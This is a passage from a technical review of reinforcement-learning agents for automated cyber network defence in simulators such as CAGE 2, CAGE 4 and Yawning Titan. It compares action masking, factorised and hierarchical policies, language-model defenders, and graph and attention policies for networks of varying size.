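The third row shows the price of an extra action. When the attacker moves first, the best possible result is 0.9 with or without decoys, because each strike infects a node before the defender can respond. The agents with decoys could have ignored them and played exactly as before. Instead they did much worse, so the larger choice made a good policy harder to find. (The harm isn't uniform, since on 20 nodes the same change reduced infections slightly, from 4.99 to 4.29.)

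In the second row, adding decoys helped greatly. A defender that moves first and has no decoys can only clean up after the previous attack, so the best it can do is again 0.9. With decoys it can prevent the attack and reach zero. Decoys also made the reward more useful for learning, because the agent can earn it in every step. Without them, a step can end with a clean network only if the attacker is idle, which is true in one step out of ten, so the agent is seldom rewarded.

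A larger action set can thus make learning easier when the added actions help the agent reach the reward. The workshop's trade-off is a sensible default, but the number of actions alone doesn't determine whether adding more will slow learning.

### Who moves first

In the same experiment, turn order also affected how well agents limited infections. Without decoys and with the +1 reward, agents kept infections at the optimum of 0.9 when the attacker moved first. When the defender moved first, with the same network, commands and reward, the optimum was still 0.9, but a quarter of the network was infected on average.

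Real attackers and defenders do not take turns, so the order in a simulator is usually just a programming decision, but it determines what the reward leaves out. If the attacker infects a third node and the defender cleans it within the same step, the observation and the reward both reflect only two infected nodes. On a real network, the attacker might have copied that machine's files before the cleanup. Bates and colleagues (2026) therefore score each step by the higher of two counts of infected nodes, one taken between the moves and one at the end.

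In that paper's mixed order, the side that goes first is random at the start and then alternates each step, so the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row. The table gives the average number of infected nodes over all five network sizes, for defenders with decoys.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no node is infected | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| +1 if none, −1 if all are infected | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
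| −1 for each infected node | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |

All the defenders did much worse with the mixed order, even though they had trained with it. Training can produce a good policy for this task, but it rarely does. On 50 nodes, the best of the 25 runs with the +1 reward averaged 0.94 infected nodes, compared with the overall average of 27 mentioned earlier.

The agent may struggle partly because it cannot see whose turn comes next. The observation lists the connections between nodes, their vulnerability and which of them are infected, but not the order of play. Because turns alternate after a random start, a defender needs memory to work out the order. If so, some of the damage comes from hidden information rather than from the double moves themselves. An experiment with recurrent agents, which have memory, could separate the two effects.

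Bates and colleagues recommend randomising the order by default, since a fixed order assumes that the attacker will always wait for the defender's reply. Hicks and colleagues prefer to avoid turns unless the real problem has a known order, and otherwise want researchers to test how sensitive their agents are to the order. The measurements so far come from simple lines of nodes in Yawning Titan. The 2026 paper also trains agents in a fast version of CAGE 2 but does not vary the order, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

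### Actions that take time

In CAGE 2, inspecting a host and rebuilding it each take one step. On a real network one might take a minute and the other an hour, and the difference affects which is the better choice. The earlier rule for a single suspected host assumed that an analysis takes one step. If it takes τ steps, with c the loss for each step the attacker holds the host and R the total loss from a rebuild, including downtime, the defender should analyse first when the probability p of a compromise satisfies

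p < R/(R + τc)

For an ordinary CAGE 2 server, where c and R are both 1, a ten-step analysis lowers the threshold for rebuilding without checking from 50 to 9 per cent, so the defender should usually skip the analysis. If the analysis is quick but the rebuild interrupts service for ten steps at 1 point per step, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. An agent trained with analysis and rebuilding taking equally long learns the 50 per cent rule, which is wrong in both cases.

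Discounting has a similar problem. Hicks and colleagues note that a fixed discount factor implies that every step covers the same amount of real time. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 30 seconds, a reward that arrives after a half-hour rebuild should count for 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent, of its value. If the environment treats the rebuild as a single step, the reward counts for 99 per cent and the agent has little reason to prefer a faster remedy.

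Some measures also take effect only after a delay. *The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* includes a version of the stop-or-continue model in which the attacker also chooses when to start and end the intrusion. In this version, each defensive measure raises the probability φ that the intrusion ends in any later step, rather than ending it immediately. If φ is 0.2, for example, an intrusion has a 51 per cent chance of surviving three more steps. A defender that still sees suspicious activity after 90 seconds can't conclude that its measure failed, so it has to choose between waiting longer and taking a more disruptive measure.

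When actions take time, the defender faces decisions such as whether to wait, whether to start a second job while the first is running, and whether to abandon a rebuild when something more urgent happens. In NetForge RL, for instance, the defender can interrupt an attack in progress by isolating its target. Hicks and colleagues recommend supporting overlapping actions, results that arrive after varying delays, and events that neither side causes, such as scheduled maintenance.

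An event-driven simulator can handle all of these without fixed time steps. It keeps a list of future events with their times and always jumps to the next one. If the defender starts a rebuild at 10:00 that will finish at 10:30, and the attacker's exploit on another server will finish at 10:04, the simulator processes the exploit first. It can then let the defender respond while the rebuild continues. The designer doesn't have to choose a turn order, because the durations of the actions determine it. However, those durations are assumptions that need checking, and the learner has to discount rewards by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions.

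CYST's *User’s documentation* describes an event-driven simulator of this kind for several agents at once. R3ACE, by Chapman, Hicks and Mavroudis, applies the idea to reinforcement learning in continuous time. Hicks and colleagues regard R3ACE's approach as best practice, but it has so far been demonstrated only on a very small problem. It is still unclear whether an agent could learn this way on a network even as large as CAGE 2's.

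## Learning with large sets of actions

A defender with many possible actions can avoid learning about each one separately by ruling out invalid actions, building actions from parts, dividing the actions among several policies, or leaving some of the choice to hand-written rules. Each method relies on an assumption about the task and fails when that assumption is wrong.

### Masking

A policy network computes a score z for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

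π(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Masking sets the score of every invalid action to minus infinity before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the agent never picks an invalid action and the valid ones share all the probability. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the second action targets a host that doesn't exist, masking it leaves 88 per cent for the first and 12 per cent for the third.

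CAGE 4 needs masking because the number of hosts changes between episodes, while each defender's action list always has room for 16 hosts per subnet. A defender with one subnet has four commands per host, two traffic commands for each of eight other zones and two commands without a target, so its list has 16 × 4 + 8 × 2 + 2 = 82 entries. If the subnet has only five hosts, 44 of the 82 are invalid. The one defender with three subnets has 3 × 80 + 2 = 242 actions. (*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* gives a range of 92 to 242 actions and 82 to 210 observation entries, and seems to have swapped the two lower figures.)

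A mask can also stop a defender from giving orders while it is busy. The H-MARL defenders in that paper can only sleep until their current action ends. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* found that switching this mask off during evaluation lowered the score by 145.98 points per episode, all from penalties for restore orders that the simulator dropped. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, get the same effect by sending a busy agent no observations, so it neither chooses nor learns from orders that never ran.

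An action mask must depend only on what the defender can know. If it removed "restore" for every uncompromised host, the remaining "restore" actions would reveal which hosts the attacker controls. Masking also can't help with faulty actions that nobody has noticed. Emerson and colleagues found that several CAGE 2 defender actions do not work as intended, and an agent choosing from the full list has to learn this by trial and error.

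### Choosing the parts of an action separately

A CAGE 2 defender with a multi-discrete output picks one of 13 commands and one of 13 hosts, so it needs 26 outputs instead of 145. Of the 169 possible pairs, 24 are duplicates, because "sleep" and "monitor" do the same thing whichever host is picked.

The more serious problem is that the agent picks the command and the host independently. Suppose the server Ent0 has a new alert and needs analysing, while the workstation User1 is known to be compromised and needs restoring. An agent that rates both responses equally gives each command and each host a probability of 50 per cent. It then restores Ent0 a quarter of the time and analyses User1 another quarter, so half of its choices are bad. The agent can learn to avoid this by settling on one of the good pairs, but until then it keeps being penalised for combinations it had no reason to try.

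Masks are weaker here too. A mask on the hosts or on the commands can't forbid a single pair.

### Picking a host, then a command

A factorised policy makes the second choice depend on the first:

π(h, c | s) = π₁(h | s) × π₂(c | s, h)

Here h is the host, c is the command and s is the agent's input. In the example, the agent chooses Ent0 and User1 with a probability of 50 per cent each. If it then always analyses Ent0 and restores User1, the two good pairs each have a probability of 50 per cent and the bad pairs have a probability of zero. The command mask can also depend on the host, since the host is already known. For a firewall rule, the same method picks the permission, then the source given the permission, then each remaining field given the earlier ones.

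For all of CAGE 2, the first step has 14 options (13 hosts and "no host") and the second has 13 commands. With 64 units in the last hidden layer, a flat list needs 145 × 65 = 9,425 parameters. The factorised version needs 1,937, of which 14 × 65 = 910 are for the host and 13 × 79 = 1,027 are for the command, whose input includes the chosen host.

Nyberg and Johnson used this method on CAGE 2. Their agent scores every host with the same function and then picks a command from the chosen host's features, so what it learns about one server also applies to similar ones. An earlier version of the method picked the command first, but they reversed the order so that the agent could act on information from a host's neighbourhood alone. Their experiment also changed the observations to a graph and removed the decoys, so it doesn't show how much the factorisation helped.

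An agent that picks a host and then a command can miss the most probable pair if it always takes the most probable option at each step. Suppose host A has a probability of 50 per cent, spread evenly over five commands, and host B has 40 per cent, with 90 per cent of that on one command. The agent picks A and then one of its commands, a pair with a probability of 10 per cent, although the best pair on B has a probability of 36 per cent.

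Another approach is to embed the actions in a continuous space, which Palmer and colleagues consider workable for cyber defence. Each action gets a position, such as a list of ten numbers, and actions with similar effects lie close together. The policy outputs a point, the program finds the few real actions nearest to it, and the agent uses a value estimate to choose among them, so it compares perhaps ten actions instead of thousands. But if the positions reflect the commands' names rather than their effects, restoring a spare workstation may lie next to restoring the operational server, and a small error in the output could shut down the factory.

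### Switching between specialised policies

In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022) tested the hierarchical defender that won the first CAGE challenge. At every step, its controller chooses between two PPO policies, one trained against the B-line attacker and one against Meander.

| Defender in CAGE 1 | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
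|---|---|---|
| Policy trained against B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Policy trained against Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Learned controller | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Matching policy every time | −10.70 | −6.12 |
| Policy picked at random | −41.68 | −33.52 |

The controller did about as well as always using the matching policy. This hierarchy divides the task by attacker rather than by action. It deals with uncertainty about the opponent, but each specialised policy still has to learn the whole action list.

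The same type of controller worked less well in CAGE 2. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that it identified B-line in 30.3 per cent of its guesses and Meander in 42.9 per cent. They tried two replacements that decide once, on the fourth step. One is a rule that classifies the attacker as Meander if it has scanned two different hosts by then. The other is a bandit, a simple learner that here records which guess has been right after each sequence of four observations. Both were right in all 1,000 test episodes.

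Recognising the attacker perfectly added little to the score. With the new specialised policies, the old controller scored −13.14 against B-line and −21.21 against Meander over 100 steps, while the rule scored −13.06 and −17.32. Replacing the specialised policies had helped far more, since the old controller scored −18.49 and −47.60 with the old ones. The rule also relies on both scripts being known in advance. If an unfamiliar attacker behaved like Meander but scanned only one host early on, the rule would choose the B-line policy, which lost 269.64 points against Meander when used alone.

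### Dividing the commands among policies

H-MARL, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2025, does divide the action list. Each CAGE 4 defender has a master policy and up to three sub-policies:

- **Investigate** analyses hosts and places decoys.
- **Recover** removes malicious processes and restores hosts.
- **Control traffic** blocks or allows traffic between zones.

For a defender with one subnet, this splits 80 of the 82 actions into groups of 32, 32 and 16. The other two commands have no target. The master policy has at most three options. Each sub-policy also receives only the information it needs, so "Recover", for instance, is given the hosts with clear signs of compromise instead of every alert.

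The Expert version trains only the sub-policies and uses a fixed master rule, which is to recover if there are signs of compromise on a host and otherwise investigate. The Meta version freezes these trained sub-policies and trains the master policy, while the Collective version trains the master policy and sub-policies together. The paper compared these versions with two kinds of non-hierarchical PPO team, over 100 episodes for each attacker.

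| Defender team in CAGE 4 | Default attacker | Attacker focused on disruption |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −173.17 |
| H-MARL Meta | −181.62 | −278.78 |
| H-MARL Collective | −237.61 | −350.21 |
| PPO, separate training | −179.80 | −247.15 |
| PPO, shared information in training | −245.66 | −332.96 |

Most of the advantage therefore comes from the hand-written master rule. With a learned master policy, the hierarchy scored no better than the separately trained PPO team against the default attacker, and worse against the one focused on disruption. Learning the master policy was three to five times faster than training a PPO team from scratch, but that comparison excludes the time spent training the sub-policies first.

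The hierarchy made the defenders more selective. The separately trained PPO team made 28 needless recoveries per episode, compared with 3.7 for Meta and 2.2 for Expert. An operator might well prefer Meta for this reason, despite the equal scores.

The main tests left out traffic control. When the researchers added it, they had no good rule for when to block traffic, since blocking also penalises the defender for interrupting users. They had the Expert version choose traffic control a quarter of the time when no host showed signs of compromise, and its training became unstable. Meta learned a stable policy. The fixed rule "recover if compromised" works well because the right response is fairly obvious, but a learned master policy becomes more useful when the right response is less clear.

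### Several defenders, one reward

Splitting the network among defenders also shortens the list of actions each one chooses from. If a single agent chose one command for each of CAGE 4's five areas at every step, a flat list of the possible combinations would have 82⁴ × 242 entries, or about 10¹⁰. Five separate defenders need only 4 × 82 + 242 = 570 outputs in total.

But the five defenders receive the same reward, which covers the whole network. If each area contributes equally and independently to the variation in that reward, only a fifth of the variation comes from a defender's own area. A defender may restore a host at the right moment and still see the reward fall because of a break-in elsewhere. The other defenders are also learning, so the effect of its actions can change during training.

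One remedy is to give the critic, the part of the learner that estimates future reward, information from every area during training. Each defender still acts on its own observations. Wang and Dechene (2024), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic in Autonomous Cyber Defense*, compared this with separate training in 25 runs per method, each with 1,000 short episodes of CAGE 4. Shared information helped a simpler algorithm but made little difference to PPO. In the H-MARL experiments it made PPO worse by 66 points. Wang and Dechene suggest that defenders in separate subnets affect each other too little for a shared critic to be useful. (They masked invalid actions in every run, so their results don't show what masking contributed.)

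Dudman and Bull instead changed the reward, because their agents needed more specific feedback to train successfully. Each agent receives a reward based on the change in health of its own segment. This removes noise from other segments, but also the incentive to protect them. A defender could leave a host compromised if it does little harm locally, even though the attacker is using it to reach the next subnet. The next subnet's defender might then keep restoring machines without knowing where the attacks come from, since each defender sees only its own segment and can send the others just eight bits per step.

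### Hand-written restrictions and the Cardiff agent

Dudman and Bull's TERLA reduces every defender's choices to five actions: do nothing, check the least compromised host for malware, and remove malware from, rebuild or place a decoy on the most compromised one. A fixed rule selects the target by ranking hosts on whether they show a malicious process, a malicious connection or both, and taking the first match. With these five actions, the agents defended as well as plain PPO and used their actions more efficiently.

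The agent no longer has to learn that a host with two alerts should get attention before a host with none, but it also can't learn a better rule. If two hosts show the same alerts and the attacker controls only the second, the agent can't select the second until the alerts change. TERLA also omits traffic blocking.

The Cardiff agent, which won CAGE 2, restricts its choices in a similar way. Its developers fixed the decoy choices with a greedy search, which takes the best immediate option at each stage, and then limited the remaining list to actions they considered useful. Just replacing eight kinds of decoy with one command per host cuts the list from 145 actions to 54.

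It is hard to say how much of the Cardiff agent's score came from learning, because published results for the obvious comparison, plain PPO with all 145 actions, differ widely. Against B-line over 100 steps, plain PPO lost 280 points in the tests by Hammar and colleagues described earlier, but only 21.5 in *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026). The Cardiff agent lost about 14, so its restrictions and other design choices could have saved anywhere from about 8 to 266 points.

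Other methods reached similar scores. BF-PPO, the particle-filter method, learned with 133 actions and lost 12.82 points, so a score near −13 does not require a short list of actions. It does not require learning either, because C-POMCP, which searches at each step instead of using a learned policy, lost 12.98 points.

A direct test would keep the fixed decoys and the short list but replace the learned policy with a simple rule, such as restoring any host where the attacker has root access. The difference between the two scores would measure how much learning added. Until someone runs this test, it remains quite possible that most of the score came from people's choice of the decoys and the list, and that the policy mainly learned when to use them.

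### Tree search with a learned model

Search can also help a learner with a long list. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ACDZero*, trained CAGE 4 defenders with a tree search that runs in a learned model of the network instead of the simulator. One network turns the observations so far into a hidden representation, and another predicts how each command would change it and what reward would follow. The search repeatedly follows the command with the highest value of

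Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the command's average result so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that point and c sets the strength of exploration.

The P in this formula makes a long list of actions manageable. The C-POMCP rule described earlier tries every available command once before repeating any. But ACDZero runs only 16 simulations per decision, so it can try at most 16 of a defender's 82 to 242 actions, and P determines which. The policy then learns to imitate the choices the search made most often, which improves P for the next search. If the policy gives a good action almost no probability, the search may never try it. ACDZero therefore adds random noise to P during training, and without this noise the score fell from −150.03 to −162.45.

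After training, the policy acts without searching, so it is as fast as any other trained network. It scored −150.03, compared with −193.68 for a graph-based PPO agent and −597.28 for ordinary PPO. The paper reports a 29.2 per cent gain over the graph-based agent, but the gain is 22.5 per cent when measured against that agent's score. Training took 30,000 episodes instead of 40,000, but each step needed 2.5 times as much computation, so total computation was nearly twice as high.

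The paper attributes the whole gain to the search, because the version without it also scored −193.68. But the standard deviation is identical too, which suggests that the paper reports one measurement twice. The result for ordinary PPO is even less informative about action lists. The separately trained PPO team in the H-MARL experiments scored −179.80 on the same challenge, using observations that included past alerts and malicious files. Better observations may matter more here than better handling of actions.

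### Language models as defenders

A language model can read an alert as text and write the name of a host and a command, so it needs no separate output for each action. In the published comparisons with trained policies, it picks from the environment's own commands, though in principle it could also write shell commands.

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, used language models to control CAGE 4 defenders. At each step, the model received the task description, its last action and the current alerts, and returned an action with a reason. The program replaced any answer it could not interpret with the "sleep" action. A team run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored an average of −2,547.2 across several attackers, compared with −493 for a trained team. The runs took 4,704.6 seconds with the language model and 45.2 seconds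 with the trained policies, not counting training.

The gap in scores is far too large to be due to chance, even with only two episodes per setting, but it doesn't measure how well a language model can defend a network under equal conditions. The prompt left out the scoring rules and warned that restoring a host disrupts users, and the model then avoided restoring hosts. The model also sometimes confused which defender had sent a message. When the prompt did not define "remove", the model took it to mean disconnecting the host, so the precision of a written command depends on how well the model understands it. Much stronger models are now available, and these scores are weak evidence of how they would perform.

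A larger language model did much better in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, which used Cyberwheel networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. A planner picks a subnet every five steps, and at each step an executor places a decoy there, isolates one of its hosts or does nothing. A PPO policy or a language model with no training on the task can fill either role. With Llama-3.3-70B in both roles, the attacker moved to another host in about 1 per cent of steps and caused almost no disruption on any of the three networks. The PPO policies had to be retrained for each network size.

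Using a language model only as the planner helped little on the larger networks. The main improvement came from letting it choose the action and the host, where the number of options grows with the network. One possible reason is that the model can output the name of the host that the alerts point to, while PPO has to learn a separate output for each host. If so, a short rule that isolates any host with a serious alert might do nearly as well, but none of the three tested combinations includes such a rule. The choice of model also mattered, since some models specialised in cybersecurity performed worse as the network grew.

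Running a language model at every step takes a lot of computation. Five CAGE 4 defenders need 2,500 model calls for a 500-step episode, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the Cyberwheel experiments ran on an Nvidia H100, a high-end data-centre chip. Martinez and colleagues use a language model only during training. Their CAGE 2 defender is an ordinary PPO agent with all 145 actions. Every tenth round of training, a Gemini model is given a summary of recent steps in which the attacker reached a new host, and it outputs recommendations to analyse, clean or restore particular hosts. The agent then receives a small bonus, at most 0.01 points, when it responds to a newly compromised host as recommended. By the published settings, a full training run of 300,000 steps needs about 13 calls.

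| Defender in CAGE 2 (100 steps) | B-line, after 100,000 training steps | B-line, after 300,000 | Meander, after 100,000 | Meander, after 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −89.7 | −21.5 | −139.9 | −30.4 |
| PPO with advice | −61.3 | −17.9 | −98.8 | −28.6 |

The advice mainly sped up learning, and by the end of training the difference was small. It isn't clear how much the language model contributed, because when its latest answer doesn't mention a newly compromised host, the program automatically recommends restoring that host and gives that action the full bonus. A fixed bonus for restoring newly compromised hosts might work as well without a language model.

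## Policies that work on networks of different sizes

A standard CAGE 2 defender can run only on a network with 13 hosts. Its policy takes 52 bits as input, four for each host, and the first layer has one weight connecting each bit to each hidden unit. Adding a fourteenth host would increase the observation to 56 bits, and the policy would have no weights for the four new bits. The policy's 145 outputs would also not include the 11 commands for the new host. A programmer could add the missing weights, but they would start out random, and the agent would need more training before it could defend the new host.

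Reordering the hosts can also make the agent fail. The program still runs, but the agent treats each host as the one that used to be in its position. *Beyond CAGE* tested agents on three altered versions of CAGE 2. The first swaps the names and operating systems of four workstations, along with the attacker's routes from them. The second swaps the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers but does not change the routes. The third keeps every host in place and adds routes for the attacker from the workstations to the servers. The table shows average scores over 100 steps for a single PPO policy and for an ensemble in which 37 PPO policies vote on each action.

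| Network | Ensemble, B-line | Ensemble, Meander | Single policy, B-line | Single policy, Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −11.5 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −22.8 |
| Workstations swapped | −54.5 | −27.6 | −27.3 | −23.4 |
| Servers swapped | −56.3 | −45.1 | −54.1 | −39.3 |
| Extra attack routes | −19.4 | −19.3 | −16.7 | −23.1 |

The two swapped networks have the same structure as the original, so a defender that looked up each host's details could have scored as well as before. The extra routes, which really do change the network, did much less harm. *Beyond CAGE* attributes the damage from swapping servers largely to decoys, since the agents had learned which decoys suit which position in the list. (Its total for the ensemble with swapped workstations, −166.2, is too high a loss, as the six scores behind it add up to −140.9.)

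Attacking agents have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) changed only the network addresses in a scenario, and policies that relied on those addresses failed.

### Padding

The simplest remedy is padding, which reserves places for hosts that may not exist. CAGE 4 reserves 16 places per subnet, so the same policy can run on any subnet with up to 16 hosts, but not on a larger one.

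With padding, the agent still has to learn about each place separately. The output weights for the twelfth place improve only in episodes where a twelfth host exists, and if training never includes one, they stay close to their random starting values. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) expect padding to work poorly even on smaller networks, because the same place can hold a different kind of machine in each network.

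### Passing messages between hosts

A graph network treats each host as a node and each connection as an edge, so hosts do not need fixed places in the input. It updates each host's numbers from those of its neighbours through message passing, which uses the same formula for every host.

Suppose a workstation U connects to a server E, which connects to an operational server O. Each host has one number h that measures suspicion. It starts at 1 for U, which has raised an alert, and at 0 for the others. A simple update rule is

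new h = h + 0.5 × (largest h among the host's neighbours)

| | U | E | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After two steps | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the first step, E's number becomes 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 because its neighbour U started at 1. O stays at 0 because its only neighbour, E, started at 0. The alert reaches O in the second step, so the number of steps determines how far information travels. Too many steps can make all the hosts' numbers nearly alike.

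Real graph networks give each host dozens of numbers and learn the update formula. Because all hosts share that formula, adding a fourth host connected to E requires no new weights. Listing the hosts in a different order doesn't change the numbers each host gets.

### One scoring function for every host

The same formulas can also score the actions on every host. In the example, analysing a host scores h and restoring it scores 4h − 2. After one message-passing step, the scores for analysing and restoring are 1 and 2 for U, 0.5 and 0 for E, and 0 and −2 for O. Softmax then gives restoring U a probability of 53 per cent. If a quiet fourth host joins, the same two formulas give it scores of 0 and −2, and the agent has eight actions.

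The scoring function takes 64 numbers per host and scores 11 commands, so it needs 11 × 65 = 715 parameters for any number of hosts. A flat output layer of the same width needs 9,295 parameters to cover the 143 host actions in CAGE 2, and 715,000 parameters for 1,000 hosts.

However, an agent that can run on a larger network may still defend it badly. If the example network grows to 1,000 hosts and the new ones are all quiet, the probability of restoring U falls from 53 per cent to 0.6 per cent, because the small probabilities for the many quiet hosts add up. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action avoids this problem, but one that samples its actions from these probabilities, as PPO does in training, will waste most of its turns on quiet hosts.

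### Attention over a list of hosts

Message passing requires a map of the connections. Attention, the mechanism behind transformers, needs only a list of hosts. From each host's numbers, it computes a query q, a key k and a value v, using the same learned weights for every host. In simplified form, host i's new numbers are a weighted average of all the values:

new hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

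Here d is the length of the queries and keys. Attention lets every host receive information from every other in a single step, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of hosts, from 169 for 13 hosts to a million for 1,000. Hicks and colleagues recommend per-host observations with either a graph network or attention when network layouts vary.

Symes Thompson and colleagues tested attention-based policies in Yawning Titan on random networks of 10, 20 and 40 nodes. The defender sees which nodes are compromised and how vulnerable each one is, and can restore a node or make it less vulnerable. They trained every policy for 10 million steps, with three seeds per setting. When the network stayed the same across episodes, the attention policy did at least as well as a standard policy. When each episode had a new network of the same size, the attention policy still learned well,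 but the standard one struggled because each position in the input no longer stood for the same node.

They then tested one attention policy from each training size on 1,000 random networks of every size. The published scores give the percentage of nodes that stay clean, which makes the same number of infections look less serious on a larger network. Converted to the average number of compromised nodes, the results are:

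| Trained on | Tested on 10 nodes | Tested on 20 nodes | Tested on 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 20 nodes | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| 40 nodes | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Most of the policies transferred almost perfectly to networks of other sizes. The exception was the transfer from 20 to 40 nodes, which left nearly twice as many nodes compromised, although the published scores differ only slightly (95.5 against 97.6). The policy trained on 40 nodes also failed badly on a few 10-node networks, scoring as low as 16.1 out of 100. The average and spread of its scores suggest about ten such failures in 1,000 episodes.

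Transfer is easy in this task, though. The defender always knows which nodes are compromised, and the attacker strikes only one per step, so the rule "restore whichever node is compromised" should work reasonably well at any size. Transfer is harder when the defender has to infer the attacker's position from uncertain alerts.

### Nyberg and Johnson's graph defender

Nyberg and Johnson ran a harder test on CAGE 2, where the defender does not see the true state. They removed hosts one at a time to make seven networks, ranging from 16 hosts to 10, counting routers. Each graph agent trained on the 13-host network for 500,000 steps against only the Meander attacker, then defended all seven networks without further training. For comparison, they trained a separate standard policy on each network.

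They scored agents by the sum of average rewards under the CAGE 2 rules and by the share of episodes with no penalty. Both figures below are averages over the seven networks.

| Defender | Penalty-free episodes | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Graph agent, four message-passing steps | 31% | −150 |
| Graph agent, three message-passing steps | 18% | −113 |
| Seven standard policies, one per network | 39% | −78 |
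| Untrained standard policies | 0% | −2,104 |

The best graph results, 31 per cent and −113, come from different agents. They are also the best of six designs on the same tests, so they probably flatter the method a little. The penalty-free percentages for the four-step agent vary widely between networks:

| Hosts | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 (training) | 12 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph agent | 10 | 4 | 44 | 34 | 0 | 34 | 89 |
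| Standard policy for that network | 49 | 0 | 77 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The graph agent was 16 percentage points behind the standard policy on the network it trained on, and an average of 7.5 points behind on the other six, so unfamiliar networks do not explain the gap. The graph agent may have learned less from the same number of steps. It did better than the standard policies on the networks with 15 and 11 hosts, so those policies are not an upper limit.

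Training a graph agent took about 40 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for a standard policy and 28 minutes for all seven standard policies. One graph agent therefore saves training time only when it covers more than ten networks. In practice, the greater saving may come from not having to update the simulator and retrain the defender each time a machine joins the network.

The result is limited because Nyberg and Johnson removed the decoys, which depend on host details missing from the CAGE 2 bit vector. The remaining commands depend mostly on signs of compromise, which mean the same thing on every host. The experiment therefore shows that a rule such as "restore a host under root control" can transfer, but not whether an agent can transfer skills that depend on what each host runs, which varies greatly between real networks. Without decoys, the scores also cannot be compared with most other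 CAGE 2 results.

### A graph defender with decoys

King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the decoys by building their graph from CybORG's full observations. It has nodes for hosts, subnets, files and open connections, and each host node includes the operating system. They compared three agents, all trained with PPO:

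- The **fixed-order agent** processes the graph but then joins the hosts' numbers into one long list, as a standard policy does.
- The **local agent** scores each host with a shared function, using information from at most two connections away.
- The **global agent** also gives that function a summary of the whole network.

On the original CAGE 2 network, their total scores were −57.30, −62.08 and −60.14 respectively, compared with −54.57 for the Cardiff agent. King and colleagues then shuffled all the hosts. The scores of the local and global agents changed by less than 2 per cent, while the fixed-order agent fell to −1,950.72, close to the −1,999.41 from random play. Taking a graph as input was therefore not enough for an agent to cope with reordering; it also needed a shared scoring function.

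Adding or removing a single host usually made little difference. The exception was removing an enterprise server, after which the local agent rarely defended the workstations and scored worse. Adding eight workstations hurt both agents, especially the global one. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, because the attacker had more machines to target. Comparing these agents with a policy trained on the larger network, like those in Nyberg and Johnson's experiment, would show how much of the loss was unavoidable.

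These agents may have needed a lot of training. The paper gives two different training lengths for CAGE 2, 100,000 episodes and one million. The main results probably used one million, because a similar agent limited to 100,000 episodes scored only −80.32. One million episodes of 100 steps is 25 times as much experience as Le and Stadler's defender had.

In Yawning Titan, King and colleagues trained each agent on one random network and tested it on 50 new networks of the same size, with 1 as a perfect score. On 40-node networks, the global agent scored 0.996, the local agent 0.93 and a standard policy 0.17. On 20-node networks, the global agent scored only 0.56, so training on one network is not always enough, even with a shared scoring function. The global agent trained on 40 nodes stayed nearly perfect on networks of up to 50 nodes, but its score then fell faster than the local agent's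 as the networks grew to 100 nodes.

King and colleagues also tested their design on CAGE 4, where the number of hosts varies. They trained five global agents independently, one for each defender. To block or allow traffic, an agent scores a pair of subnets with another shared function, so these actions don't need a fixed list either. The team placed fifth in the competition and first among entries that did not rely on hand-written rules. According to King and colleagues, the organisers thought the main weakness of the other multi-agent learning entries was that they failed to adapt to the changing networks.

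The top four entries used hand-written rules, which can also run on a network of any size. For example, the rule "Restore any host with a malicious process" works for 5 hosts or 500. Training a policy is worthwhile only if it outperforms such rules, and no learned policy in this competition outperformed these four entries.

### Generality against performance on one known network

These results favour a specialised policy for a network that never changes. The *Beyond CAGE* ensemble scored −57.14 in total on the original network, only 3 points better than King and colleagues' global agent. Swapping the two servers lowered the ensemble's score to −172.3, while reordering left the global agent's score essentially unchanged. If such a swap went unnoticed more than about 3 per cent of the time, the global agent would do better on average. If the operator knew about the change in advance, they could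 instead retrain the ensemble.

Training on a wider range of networks can also reduce performance. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) trained graph agents on between 4 and 1,024 randomly generated variations of CAGE 2, against both attackers. Performance fell as the number of layouts rose. Their two stronger designs stayed comparable to the Cardiff agent with up to 128 layouts, but the simplest did so only with up to 16. Training lasted two million steps, which would allow only about 20 episodes of 100 steps on each of 1,024 layouts. The decline may therefore reflect too little practice on each layout, and longer training could reduce it.

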